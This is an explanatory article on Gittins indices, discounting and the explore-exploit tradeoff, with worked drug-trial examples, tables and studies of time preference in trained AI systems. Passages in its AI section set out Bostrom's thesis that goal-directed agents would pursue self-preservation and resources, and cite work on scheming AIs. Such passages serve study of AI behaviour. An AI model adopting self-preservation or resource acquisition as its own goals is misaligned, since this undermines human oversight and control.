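# Gittins indices and the explore-exploit tradeoff under discounting

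## The choice between a known method and an untried one

The Gittins index is a number that measures the value of an uncertain option to someone who can try it, observe the results and drop it if they disappoint. The British statistician John Gittins and D. M. Jones introduced it in the early 1970s to solve bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are partly unknown and can learn about an option only by choosing it. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them has to decide which lever to pull next. Options are therefore called "arms".

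A doctor treats one patient after another for the same illness and must choose between two drugs each time. The standard drug cures 60% of patients, and long records leave no doubt about the figure. The other drug is new and untried, and the doctor regards every cure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, the new drug is probably worse, because its expected cure rate is 50% and there is a 60% chance that its true rate is below the standard drug's. But there is also a 10% chance that it cures more than 90% of patients.

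Each patient is one round of the problem. If a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the standard drug is worth 0.6 a round on average. A doctor who cares about the expected number of cures can treat it as if it yielded exactly 0.6 every time. The known option is one that yields the same amount λ in every round with certainty, and here λ = 0.6. The doctor exploits by giving the next patient the drug that currently looks best, and explores by giving the other one in order to learn from the result. The Cambridge mathematician Peter Whittle, quoted in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, saw in bandit problems "a conflict evident in all human action: information versus immediate payoff".

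How the doctor should settle that conflict depends on how much the later patients count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses this. The agent (whoever or whatever makes the choices) multiplies a reward by γ for each round of delay, so a reward two rounds away is multiplied by γ². In one of Weber's illustrations, a gambler collects 5, 6, 3 and 10 in the first four rounds, a total of 24. With γ = 0.9 the four payments are worth 5 + 5.4 + 2.43 + 7.29, or about 20.1, and with γ = 0.5 they are worth 10. In a discounted bandit problem, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of this weighted sum over infinitely many rounds.

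### How one trial changes a belief

The doctor's probabilities for the new drug's cure rate are called the prior before any results come in and the posterior afterwards. For options that either succeed or fail, statisticians usually describe both with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its height at a cure rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, which matches the doctor's view that every rate is equally likely.

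A cure multiplies the height of the curve at each θ by θ, because θ is the chance of a cure if that rate is the true one. A failure multiplies it by 1−θ. Either way the result is another Beta curve, so the whole update comes down to adding 1 to one of the parameters:

- after a success, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b);
- after a failure, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + 1).

If the doctor starts from Beta(1, 1), one cure changes the doctor's belief to Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and one failure changes it to Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. After s cures and f failures, the expected cure rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). As results accumulate, each new one generally changes this rate less. One cure raises it from 0.5 to 0.67 for an untried drug, but only from 0.5 to about 0.505 for a drug with 50 cures and 50 failures.

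Before the trial, the two possible posteriors, 2/3 and 1/3, are equally likely and average to the prior of 1/2. So the doctor cannot expect the trial to make the new drug look better. The trial is useful because the doctor can treat later patients differently depending on the result.

### Why the highest expected payoff can be the wrong choice

The obvious rule, called greedy, is to take the option with the highest expected payoff in the current round. A doctor who follows it compares 0.6 for the standard drug with 0.5 for the new one and prescribes the standard drug. The doctor learns nothing about the new drug this way, so the comparison is the same for every later patient, and the new drug is never tried even if it would cure everybody.

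A slightly less crude plan is to give the new drug to one patient, keep using it for good if that patient recovers, and otherwise return to the standard drug for good. The first patient's expected outcome is worse by 0.1 than with the standard drug. Half the time the patient recovers, the new drug's expected cure rate rises to 2/3, and each later patient gains 2/3 − 0.6, or 1/15. The other half of the time, later patients get the standard drug and lose nothing. The average gain is therefore 1/30 per later patient, so without discounting, the gains to three later patients offset the first patient's expected loss.

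With discounting, the later rounds have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this weight is 9, so the plan loses 0.1 now and gains 0.3 later, for a total value of 6.2, compared with 6 for the standard drug alone. At γ = 0.5 the weight is 1, and the plan still loses 0.1 now but gains only about 0.03 later. The plan breaks even at γ = 0.75. A better plan, which also drops the new drug if it starts well and then fails repeatedly, would break even at a somewhat lower γ.

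The trial can be worthwhile, despite the poor odds, because the standard drug remains available. Scully and Terenin (2025) illustrate this with two boxes in *The Gittins Index*. Someone has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 to open a closed box, which is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing. The closed box alone is worth an average of 7 − 1 = 6, but they can still take the 10 if it is empty. Opening it therefore gives an even chance of 14 or 10, less the fee of 1, for an average of 11, compared with 10 for taking the open box now.

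The greedy rule can also fail when both options are uncertain. In an example of Weber's, one drug has cured 2 patients out of 5 and another 6 out of 13. From flat priors, the expected cure rates are 3/7 (about 0.43) and 7/15 (about 0.47), so a greedy doctor picks the second. At γ = 0.9, the first is a slightly better choice. Its estimate is based on eight fewer results, so new results change it more. Two cures in a row would raise it to 0.56, but would raise the other drug's estimate only to 0.53.

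### From Thompson to Gittins

William R. Thompson, an American biostatistician, published the medical version of the problem in 1933. He proposed assigning each new patient at random, with each treatment's chance of being chosen equal to the current probability that it is the better one. This rule is easy to carry out and shifts patients towards the better treatment as evidence comes in, but Thompson did not derive it as the best possible rule.

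Allied analysts worked on the problem during the Second World War but did not solve it either. According to Whittle, it exhausted them so much that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as a weapon of intellectual sabotage. Kelly repeats the joke in *Peter Whittle, 1927-2021* (2021) and dates the first formulation of the problem to the war, though Thompson's paper is several years older.

The version with coins comes from Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. A player has a fixed number of tosses to divide between two coins of unknown bias, and wins a dollar for every head. Robbins took this to be a simplified form of the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it wins, in the worst case, an average of 50 cents a toss less than one who knows which coin is better. A very primitive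 kind of learning, keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails, reduces that worst-case loss to 17.2 cents over a long run.

Robbins also described a rule that reserves certain rounds, increasingly rare as the game goes on, for tossing each coin regardless of its record. In all other rounds the player uses the coin with the higher average so far. The average loss per toss, compared with always using the better coin, eventually shrinks to zero. However, the rule does not settle how much the player should give up along the way, and Robbins stated that nobody knew the optimum.

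Robbins's coin problem has neither a prior nor discounting. Richard Bellman added both in 1956 for the case of one known option and one untried option, which is the doctor's problem. He used dynamic programming, which values each choice by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best choices that can follow. This is manageable with a single untried option, because only that option's record changes from round to round. With several, the agent has to value every combination of records. If there are ten untried drugs and each has had at most ten trials, each drug has 66 possible records, and the ten together have 66¹⁰, which is more than a billion billion.

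Gittins's 1968 doctoral thesis was on how to allocate resources in chemical research, where the same difficulty arises with projects in place of drugs. Gittins and Jones avoided it by evaluating each option separately instead of working through the combinations. They gave each option an index, defined as the guaranteed reward per round that would be exactly as attractive as starting on that option with the right to stop. Under their assumptions, the agent does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. The ten drugs require at most 660 indices. Gittins and Jones presented the result in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974.

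The solution surprised people who knew the field. Whittle told a story, repeated by Weber and by Scully and Terenin, about a well-known colleague who heard the suggestion that someone had solved the bandit problem and replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

### Why the question comes up for AI

A doctor, a gambler and a research manager all have to decide how much of what already works to give up for the chance of something better. An artificial agent pursuing a goal of its own would face the same choice, and some predictions about how such agents would behave depend on how they would make it.

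The best-known of these predictions is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it adopts because they help it achieve the final ones. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would be useful for almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and acquiring resources.

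Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean, at its simplest, the search for more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into outputs that the agent values. A software agent would have reason to want algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, and an agent that builds things would have reason to want engineering methods that use less material and energy, whatever it builds. Bostrom expects this reason to be strong for a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, because it could use better technology to shape the world as it preferred. He gives self-replicating spacecraft as one probable product.

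Bostrom qualifies this by noting that the agent has to weigh the benefits of a better technology against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what is already there. Even an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if developing it took more than its expected use justified. Bostrom gives the example of an agent with a very high discount rate, which means a low γ in the terms used above. Bostrom also points out that in the standard formal models, information is worth exactly as much as it improves the agent's decisions, so its value is never negative, and is zero if no decision will ever depend on it. The result of the doctor's trial, for example, matters only because a cure would change what later patients receive, and the trial can still be a mistake if what is given up to run it is worth more than that change.

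The claim that many goal-directed agents would invest in better technology depends on how each agent would compare using its current method with looking for another. Bostrom names considerations on both sides but gives no formula for weighing them. The Gittins index is such a formula for one class of problems. How patient would an agent have to be, how unsure about the untried method, and how few resources would the research have to take, before exploring was better than exploiting? Would that hold for most of the goals an agent might have, or only for some?

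## Setting the discount factor

The doctor's simple plan of testing the new drug on one patient was worthwhile only when γ was above 0.75, so an agent has to set γ before it can evaluate an untried option. To choose γ, it has to ask why later rewards should count for less in its own case.

### Reasons to discount

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare how biologists, economists and machine-learning researchers treat discounting, and trace it to three broad origins. The first is impatience, where the agent simply prefers to have a reward earlier. The second is hazard, the chance that either the agent or the reward will be gone by the later date. The third is a change in the standard the agent uses to measure rewards, such as inflation or economic growth.

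A constant hazard of stopping gives the same expected total as discounting. Suppose the doctor counts every patient equally, but after each patient there is a chance of 1−γ that the clinic closes for good. The doctor treats the second patient with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the chances of a cure in each round that takes place, the expected number of cures is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. This is the discounted sum, with the powers of γ serving as survival probabilities instead of weights. For example, if a machine offers payments of 5, 6, 3 and 10 over four rounds but has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each round, a gambler who does not discount can expect a total of 20.1. A gambler with γ = 0.9 would give the same payments a value of 20.1 if the machine could not break down.

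The hazard can be included in γ only if it is the same whichever option the agent chooses. If using the new drug could itself get the clinic closed, the doctor would have to count that risk against the drug instead.

Another reason to discount is that money received sooner can be invested. If an agent can invest 100 today and have 105 in a year, then 105 in a year is worth 100 to it now, and γ for a delay of one year is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. This reasoning applies only to rewards that the agent can invest, such as a company's profits from a working method, and not to rewards such as curing a patient.

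When several of these reasons apply, their rates add up. If a project's budget could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the project faces cancellation at a rate of 45% a year, its total discount rate is 50% a year. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals, so it is far too small to explain their impatience.

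### From a yearly rate to a factor per trial

People usually state discount rates per year, while γ applies to one round. The conversion is

γ = exp(−r × length of a trial in years),

where r is the yearly rate, compounded continuously. At r = 50%, a reward a year away keeps exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its value, and not half. The equivalent return on an investment that pays out once a year would be 65%.

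The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), indicates roughly how far ahead an agent looks. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and, if γ comes from hazard, the average number of rounds before the end. It is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so small differences in γ matter a great deal near 1.

| Time per trial | γ at 5% a year | Effective horizon | γ at 50% a year | Effective horizon |
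|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.99986 | 7,300 trials | 0.9986 | 731 trials |
| Month | 0.9958 | 241 trials | 0.959 | 24.5 trials |
| Year | 0.951 | 20.5 trials | 0.607 | 2.5 trials |

The horizon in calendar time hardly depends on the length of a trial. It is about 20 years at an annual discount rate of 5% and between 2 and 2.5 years at 50%. But shorter trials fit more decisions into that time, which gives the agent more chances to use what it learned from the first ones. With monthly trials, even an agent that discounts at 50% a year has a discount factor per trial well above the doctor's break-even point of 0.75. With yearly trials the factor falls below 0.75, and the simple plan loses. The length of a trial has to include the wait for the result. If a drug takes a year to show its effect, a trial lasts at least a year, even if the doctor sees patients every day.

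*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes software that learns to control a rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves travel around a ring. Its developers wanted the software to look ahead over the same physical time however often it adjusted the engine, so they set the horizon in steps, 1/(1−γ), equal to that time divided by the length of a step. γ therefore has to rise as the steps get shorter.

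Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth round. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines the horizon as the number of rounds after which only a chosen fraction of the weight remains. With a fraction of 5%, the horizon is 29 rounds for γ = 0.9, 299 for γ = 0.99 and 2,995 for γ = 0.999. This definition also works when the weights do not shrink by a constant factor.

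*Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Goel and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which γ changes which option the agent should choose first. One option has a Beta(1, 2) distribution and an expected payoff of 1/3, and the other has a Beta(105, 105) distribution and an expected payoff of 1/2. At γ = 0, the agent should choose the second option. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰, it should start with the first, because it would lose almost nothing from a few failures compared with what it would gain if that option proved better.

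### Other ways of weighting the future

Some tasks end on a known date. If the doctor will treat exactly 20 patients and each counts fully, the weight is 1 up to the 20th patient and 0 afterwards. The simple plan needs three later patients to make up for the first, so starting it is worthwhile up to the 16th patient, breaks even on the 17th and loses after that. With a constant hazard, it would make no difference when the doctor started, because the expected number of remaining patients stays the same for as long as the clinic is open.

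An agent with a deadline has to know how much time is left. In an experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a program moved around a grid with two goals. Without access to the clock, it always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not get there in time, but with access it learned to stay put in those cases.

Experiments on people and animals often find that the discount rate falls with delay. The usual formula gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures how steep the discounting is. This is hyperbolic discounting, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a learning program that acts on it. It can make an agent change its plans. Take k = 1 per year and an experiment that costs 100 when it starts and returns 150 a year later:

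- Started now, the experiment is worth −100 + 150/2 = −25.
- Started in two years, it is worth −100/3 + 150/4, or about +4, as seen from today.

The agent plans to run the experiment in two years. When that time comes, it recalculates from the new present, gets −25 again and postpones the experiment, so it always intends to explore but never does. With a constant γ, a two-year delay would multiply both the cost and the return by the same number, so a plan that looked good in advance would still look good when it was time to act.

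A falling discount rate can also arise when the discount factor is constant but the agent does not know its value, perhaps because it does not know how likely its task is to end. The statistician Donald Berry studied bandit problems with random discounting of this kind. The agent should average the weights that the possible values of γ give to a reward, not the values themselves. If γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99, a reward 50 rounds away has an average weight of 0.31, while the average factor of 0.945 would give it only 0.06. Nearly all of the weight on distant rewards comes from the possibility that the chance of ending in each round is low.

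Tannira and Bettencourt show that if uncertainty about the hazard rate follows a Gamma distribution, the averaged weights form a generalized hyperbola. In one special case, the weights are exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the expected hazard rate.

An agent that discounts for this reason need not change its plans, though, because surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. In the example above, two years of survival would lower the expected hazard from 1 a year to 1/3. The weight on a reward one year ahead would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, the experiment would be worth −100 + 112.5 = +12.5, and the agent would go ahead as planned. The agent reverses its plan only if it restarts the same hyperbola at each new date. In both cases, the weights don't shrink by a constant factor, which the proof of the index rule for several options requires.

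If an agent neither discounts nor expects an end, the sum of its rewards is usually infinite. A drug that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 90% both produce infinitely many cures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the long-run average reward as a separate objective for such tasks, and the average ranks the second drug higher. But the average is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite number of rounds, so it is the same whether a doctor tests the drugs on ten patients or ten thousand before finding out which is better. Other criteria for undiscounted learning count the reward lost while the agent learns.

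### Discounting in trained AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes actions that led to reward more likely. Most such algorithms have a discount factor, γ, which determines how much they credit an action for later rewards. The length of a training episode determines which rewards they count at all. The training γ is distinct from the system's learned time preference, which is the weight its own choices give to later outcomes. To predict what the system will explore, a Gittins index would need to use this learned time preference as its discount factor.

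Developers often choose the training discount factor because it makes learning work. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) used tasks of up to 2,000 steps in which the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted by about 0.00004. Yet of the three values tested (0.99, 0.9975 and 1), the lower ones led to better undiscounted results on every task. A low γ may hurt performance in other settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) suggests that performance drops when episodes run longer than the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

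For language models, nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The model often receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer, so a γ below 1 would make a long correct answer earn less than a short one. Experiments with lower values have mostly found what this suggests:

- In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of γ brought the number of turns down towards the optimum of about 5.6.
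- *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter reasoning at the same accuracy in four models, but also finds that too much discounting favors short answers even when they are less often right.
- Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained models of three sizes to carry out tasks across several applications. With γ = 0.95 the models took fewer turns and failed more of the hard tasks, and γ = 1 gave better results at every size.

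*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found an effect closer to exploration. With a lower γ on the reward for correctness, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that did not seem to lead directly to an answer. So the training discount factor does change behavior, but it applies per word or per turn. A model that has learned to finish in six guesses has not necessarily learned to prefer money today to money next year.

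Episode length does not determine the right discount factor either. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) warns that the episode a developer has in mind can be shorter than the span over which training rewards the model. For instance, someone might regard predicting a single next word as an episode, although training also rewards internal processing that helps predict later words.

Repeated retraining can stretch the span much further, so even short-sighted training can lead to far-sighted behavior. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a video recommender that picks only the next video, using a forecast of how long the user will then keep watching. Each new version learns from sessions that the previous version shaped, and picks the videos that led to the longest sessions. If the forecasts are accurate enough, repeating this produces the same recommendations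 as planning over the whole session would. This result is theoretical, and accurate forecasts are hard to get in practice.

The most direct way to measure a learned time preference is to offer the system choices between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 language models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month to five years. The choices implied interest rates from 3.8% to 11.4% a year. Most models were fairly consistent, and changing the user's name had no significant effect in the six models tested for it. These rates may not show impatience, since a model could be choosing sensibly for a user who can earn about 5% elsewhere.

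Other tests give less clear results. Using a standard questionnaire, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) that language models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. At the models' rates, with delays counted in days as is usual for this questionnaire, a reward a year away would keep roughly 40 to 60% of its value, compared with about 95% at an interest rate of 5%. After excluding models with no consistent pattern, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models showed no consistent pattern.

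Prompt wording also affects these choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), future-oriented prompts led two reasoning models to choose later rewards. None of these studies of money choices varied the training discount factor or the episode length, so they cannot show how much either contributes to the preferences they measured.

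A model's choices over a long task may differ from its choices in a questionnaire. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a test in which models bought stock for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Customers who received too little ordered less in later weeks. Models noted this connection in writing in 69 of the 323 runs with such customers, but in only 12 of those 69 did they also protect every customer's deliveries within three days. This could be a failure to carry out a plan, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the models cared little about later profit.

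The same researchers then trained an open model on the final 5 to 30 days of simulated quarters and tested it on full quarters at a new business. It withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter, down from 5.8 times before training, so a habit learned in short episodes carried over to a much longer task. But the test instructions already included protecting customers from the first day, and the profit gain of $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, was too uncertain to show that the model had become better at trading present costs against later returns.

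## Pricing one untried option

Once γ is fixed, the new drug's Gittins index is how good the standard drug would have to be before the new one was no longer worth trying. The index has two definitions that look different but always give the same number.

### The sure payment that leaves the agent indifferent

Suppose the agent has two options, the uncertain one and a known option with reward λ. It can start on the uncertain option and switch to the known one at any time. If λ is very low, it should start on the uncertain option, and if λ is very high, it should take the known option at once. The Gittins index of the uncertain option is the λ at which these two choices are equally good.

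There is only one such λ. If λ rises by 0.01, an agent that takes the known option from the start gains 0.01 in every round. An agent that starts with the uncertain option gains it only in the rounds after it switches, so it misses at least the first. Raising λ therefore always favors the known option, which is better at any λ above the one where the two options are equal. Scully and Terenin prove this for a wide class of options.

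Switching is also final, because the agent learns nothing more about the uncertain option afterwards. The agent therefore only has to decide when to give up the uncertain option, so Whittle described the known option as retirement on a lump sum M. A payment of λ in every round has a total value of λ/(1−γ), so the index is (1−γ)M, where M is the lump sum that makes the agent indifferent between retiring and continuing. At γ = 0.9, an index of 0.7 corresponds to a lump sum of 7.

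### The best average over all stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance whether the agent will continue with an option or drop it after each possible run of results. "Stop after ten trials", "stop at the first failure" and "never stop" are stopping rules. "Stop just before the first failure" is not, because the agent would have to know a result before it came in.

For any stopping rule, the agent can work out two totals. The expected discounted reward, R, is what it collects on average while using the option, with each reward weighted by the usual power of γ. The expected discounted time, T, is the average total weight of the rounds it spends on the option. R/T is then an average reward per unit of discounted time, and the Gittins index is the largest such average that any stopping rule can achieve, provided that the rule includes at least one trial:

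index = max over stopping rules of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where τ is the number of rounds before the agent stops and E stands for the expected value. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, use this form.

To see why the two definitions agree, suppose the agent follows some stopping rule and then takes the known option. Compared with taking the known option from the start, it gains R and gives up λT, so it does better if λ is less than R/T. Some stopping rule is therefore worth following if λ is below the largest R/T, and none is if λ is above it. The agent is indifferent when λ equals the largest R/T.

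For the doctor's new drug, with every cure rate equally likely and γ = 0.9, several rules are simple enough to work out by hand:

| Stopping rule | Discounted reward R | Discounted time T | R/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.500 |
| Keep the drug for good if the first patient recovers, otherwise drop it | 3.50 | 5.50 | 0.636 |
| Drop the drug at the first failure, whenever it comes | 1.73 | 2.56 | 0.677 |
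| Keep the drug for good if the first two patients recover, otherwise drop it at the first failure | 2.83 | 4.15 | 0.681 |

The second rule is the doctor's simple plan from earlier. At γ = 0.75 its R/T is exactly 0.6, so it broke even with a standard drug that cures 60% of patients.

The index is 0.703, the value reached by the best rule. Under that rule, the drug is dropped if either of the first two patients fails to recover, but one failure is allowed after two initial cures. In general, the best rule is to continue until the option's index first falls below its starting value (Dhankhar, Mishra and Bodas, 2024, *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index*).

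### When one trial settles the matter

The index has a simple formula when a single trial reveals what an option will pay in every round. Suppose such an option pays either 1 every time, with probability p, or 0 every time.

If the option is good, the agent keeps it and receives 1/(1−γ) in total. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing in the first round and takes the known option from the second round on, which is worth γλ/(1−γ). At the index, trying the option is worth as much as taking the known option at once:

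p/(1−γ) + (1−p)γλ/(1−γ) = λ/(1−γ).

Multiplying by 1−γ gives p + (1−p)γλ = λ, and therefore

λ = p/(1 − γ(1−p)).

Dividing the agent's expected discounted reward by its expected discounted time gives the same result. The reward is p/(1−γ), and the time is p/(1−γ) + (1−p), because the agent drops a bad option after one round.

If the known option yields 0.5 per round and p is 0.1, the uncertain option's expected payoff in the first round is 0.1, so trying it loses 0.4 on average. There is a 10% chance that it is good, in which case the agent gains 0.5 in every later round, so the average gain is 0.05 per later round. Later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1−γ), so the trial is worth 0.05γ/(1−γ) − 0.4.

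| γ | Index at p = 0.1 | Most the agent would pay for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 4.95 − 0.4 = 4.55 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 49.95 − 0.4 = 49.55 |

The agent breaks even at γ = 8/9, an effective horizon of nine rounds. At γ = 0 the index equals the expected payoff, 0.1. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.92, even though the option has a 90% chance of being worthless. The learning premium is the index minus the expected payoff, here 0.82.

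The index hardly changes between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, while the payment rises elevenfold. The index is a rate per round and can't exceed 1 here, but the payment is a total over all future rounds, and later rounds count for more as γ rises. At γ = 0.999 the payment is 49.55, about a tenth of the 500 that the known option alone is worth.

A high index therefore does not mean that a trial is worth a lot. If the known option pays 0.9 and γ is 0.99, the agent should still try the uncertain option, because 0.92 is more than 0.9. But it loses 0.8 on average in the first round and gains 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 later, so it would pay at most 0.19 for the opportunity. (Research with an upfront fee has its own version of the index, which takes the fee into account.)

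### When the evidence arrives gradually

A doctor cannot learn a drug's cure rate from one patient's recovery, and might have reason to continue or stop after any number of patients. The index has no simple formula in this case, but a short program can compute it to any accuracy. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) describes the method.

Let V(a, b) be how much better off the agent is with access to the uncertain option than with the known option alone, when its belief is Beta(a, b). The expected payoff is m = a/(a+b), and

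V(a, b) = max{ m − λ + γ[m·V(a+1, b) + (1−m)·V(a, b+1)], 0 }.

The first term in the curly brackets is the value of one more trial. It is the gain or loss in this round plus the discounted value of the two beliefs that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. The 0 is the value of switching to the known option.

The difficulty is that each V depends on two others, without end. The program deals with this in three steps:

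1. Truncate. Choose a number of trials, N, and assume that the agent learns nothing after them. It then keeps whichever option looks better for good, so V at that point is (m − λ)/(1−γ), or 0 if m is below λ.
2. Work backwards. Use the formula to compute V for every belief the agent could hold after N−1 trials, then after N−2, and so on back to the start.
3. Bisect on λ. If V at the start is above 0, the index is higher than the λ just tried, and otherwise it is no higher. Try the midpoint of the range that remains, and repeat until the range is narrow enough.

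With N = 2 this is easy to do by hand, for example with γ = 0.9 and a trial value of λ = 0.6. After two cures the belief is Beta(3, 1), with an expected payoff of 0.75, so V is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. After any other pair of results V is 0. Going back one step, after one cure V is 0.067 + 0.9 × (2/3) × 1.5 = 0.967, and after one failure it is 0. At the start, V is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.967 = 0.335. That is above 0, so the index is above 0.6.

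At λ = 0.7 the same steps give −0.08 for starting on the new drug, so the known option is better. Continuing to bisect gives 0.681, which matches the last rule in the table of stopping rules. Looking three trials ahead raises the index to 0.695, and the limit for large N is 0.703. Truncating can only make the index too low, because an agent that stops learning gives up some useful choices.

Edwards narrows the initial range with two quick estimates. The lower one assumes that the agent learns nothing after the first trial, and the upper one assumes that the first trial reveals the option's true quality. For the new drug at γ = 0.9, the estimates are 0.636 and 0.760, and halving the range between them eleven times gives the index to within 0.0001.

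A patient agent has to look further ahead. Starting from a flat prior, Edwards found an error of 0.0001 with N = 60 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the error was still 0.0056 with N = 200 and fell to 0.00001 with N = 800. These errors are probably larger than necessary. Edwards reports an error of 0.0083 with N = 20 at γ = 0.9, which the hand calculation matches with only three trials. This is likely because Edwards's printed formula for the value at the cutoff already includes a factor of γ^N, and working backwards then discounts that value a second time.

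### Published values, and a trap in reading them

Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published tables for γ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and Villar and colleagues published one for γ = 0.99. Starting from a flat prior, the indices are:

| Results so far | Expected payoff | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.870 |
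| 1 success | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.800 | 0.910 |
| 1 failure | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.426 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.536 | 0.568 | 0.670 |

Consider a doctor whose standard drug cures 60% of patients. In the table, the new drug's index at γ = 0.5 is below 0.6, so the doctor never tries it. At the three higher values of γ the index is above 0.6, so the doctor gives the new drug to a first patient. If that patient doesn't recover, the index at γ = 0.9 falls to 0.5 and the doctor returns to the standard drug. At γ = 0.99 the index is still 0.70, so a second patient gets the new drug. After a second failure the index falls to 0.567, and the doctor returns to the standard drug.

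The last row has the same expected payoff as the first but a much smaller learning premium. After eight results, the premium has fallen by at least two-thirds at γ = 0.9 and below, and by a little over half at γ = 0.99. In Weber's example at γ = 0.9, this premium was enough to make the less-tested drug the better choice. At γ = 0.99 it can outweigh a larger difference in expected payoff. Villar and colleagues point out that an option with one success and two failures (expected payoff 0.4, index 0.673) then ranks above one with five successes and five failures (expected payoff 0.5, index 0.650).

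They also computed indices for trials with a fixed number of patients and no discounting. The index is the same ratio, but the stopping rule cannot run past the last patient. An untried drug's index is 0.856 with 80 patients left and 0.811 with 40. It falls to 0.5 with one left, because no later patient can benefit from what the doctor learns.

Anyone who looks up an index should check whether the table includes the prior in its counts. Both of these sources do, so they list an untried option with a flat prior under one success and one failure. *Gittens Index*, an online glossary entry that reprints some of Gittins's values for γ = 0.75, for example, wrongly gives 0.7465 as the index of an option that has won twice in three pulls. With a flat prior, that is the index after one win in one pull. The index after two wins and one loss is 0.661, which is listed under three wins and two losses.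 The entry also equates the index with an immediate payout of 0.7465, but it is a payment of that size in every round.

The counts differ in other sources. *Gittins Allocation Indices* describes tables arranged by the number of times the agent has chosen an option and the number of times it has paid off. Edwards's R package *Gittins* accepts either successes and failures or successes and total observations, and includes the prior in both. Units also vary. Katehakis and Derman list lump sums, so their entry for the untried drug at γ = 0.9 is 7.028, which must be multiplied by 1−γ. Readers can check a table by finding the untried option with a flat prior, whose index at γ = 0.9 should be 0.703.

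### Starting again instead of retiring

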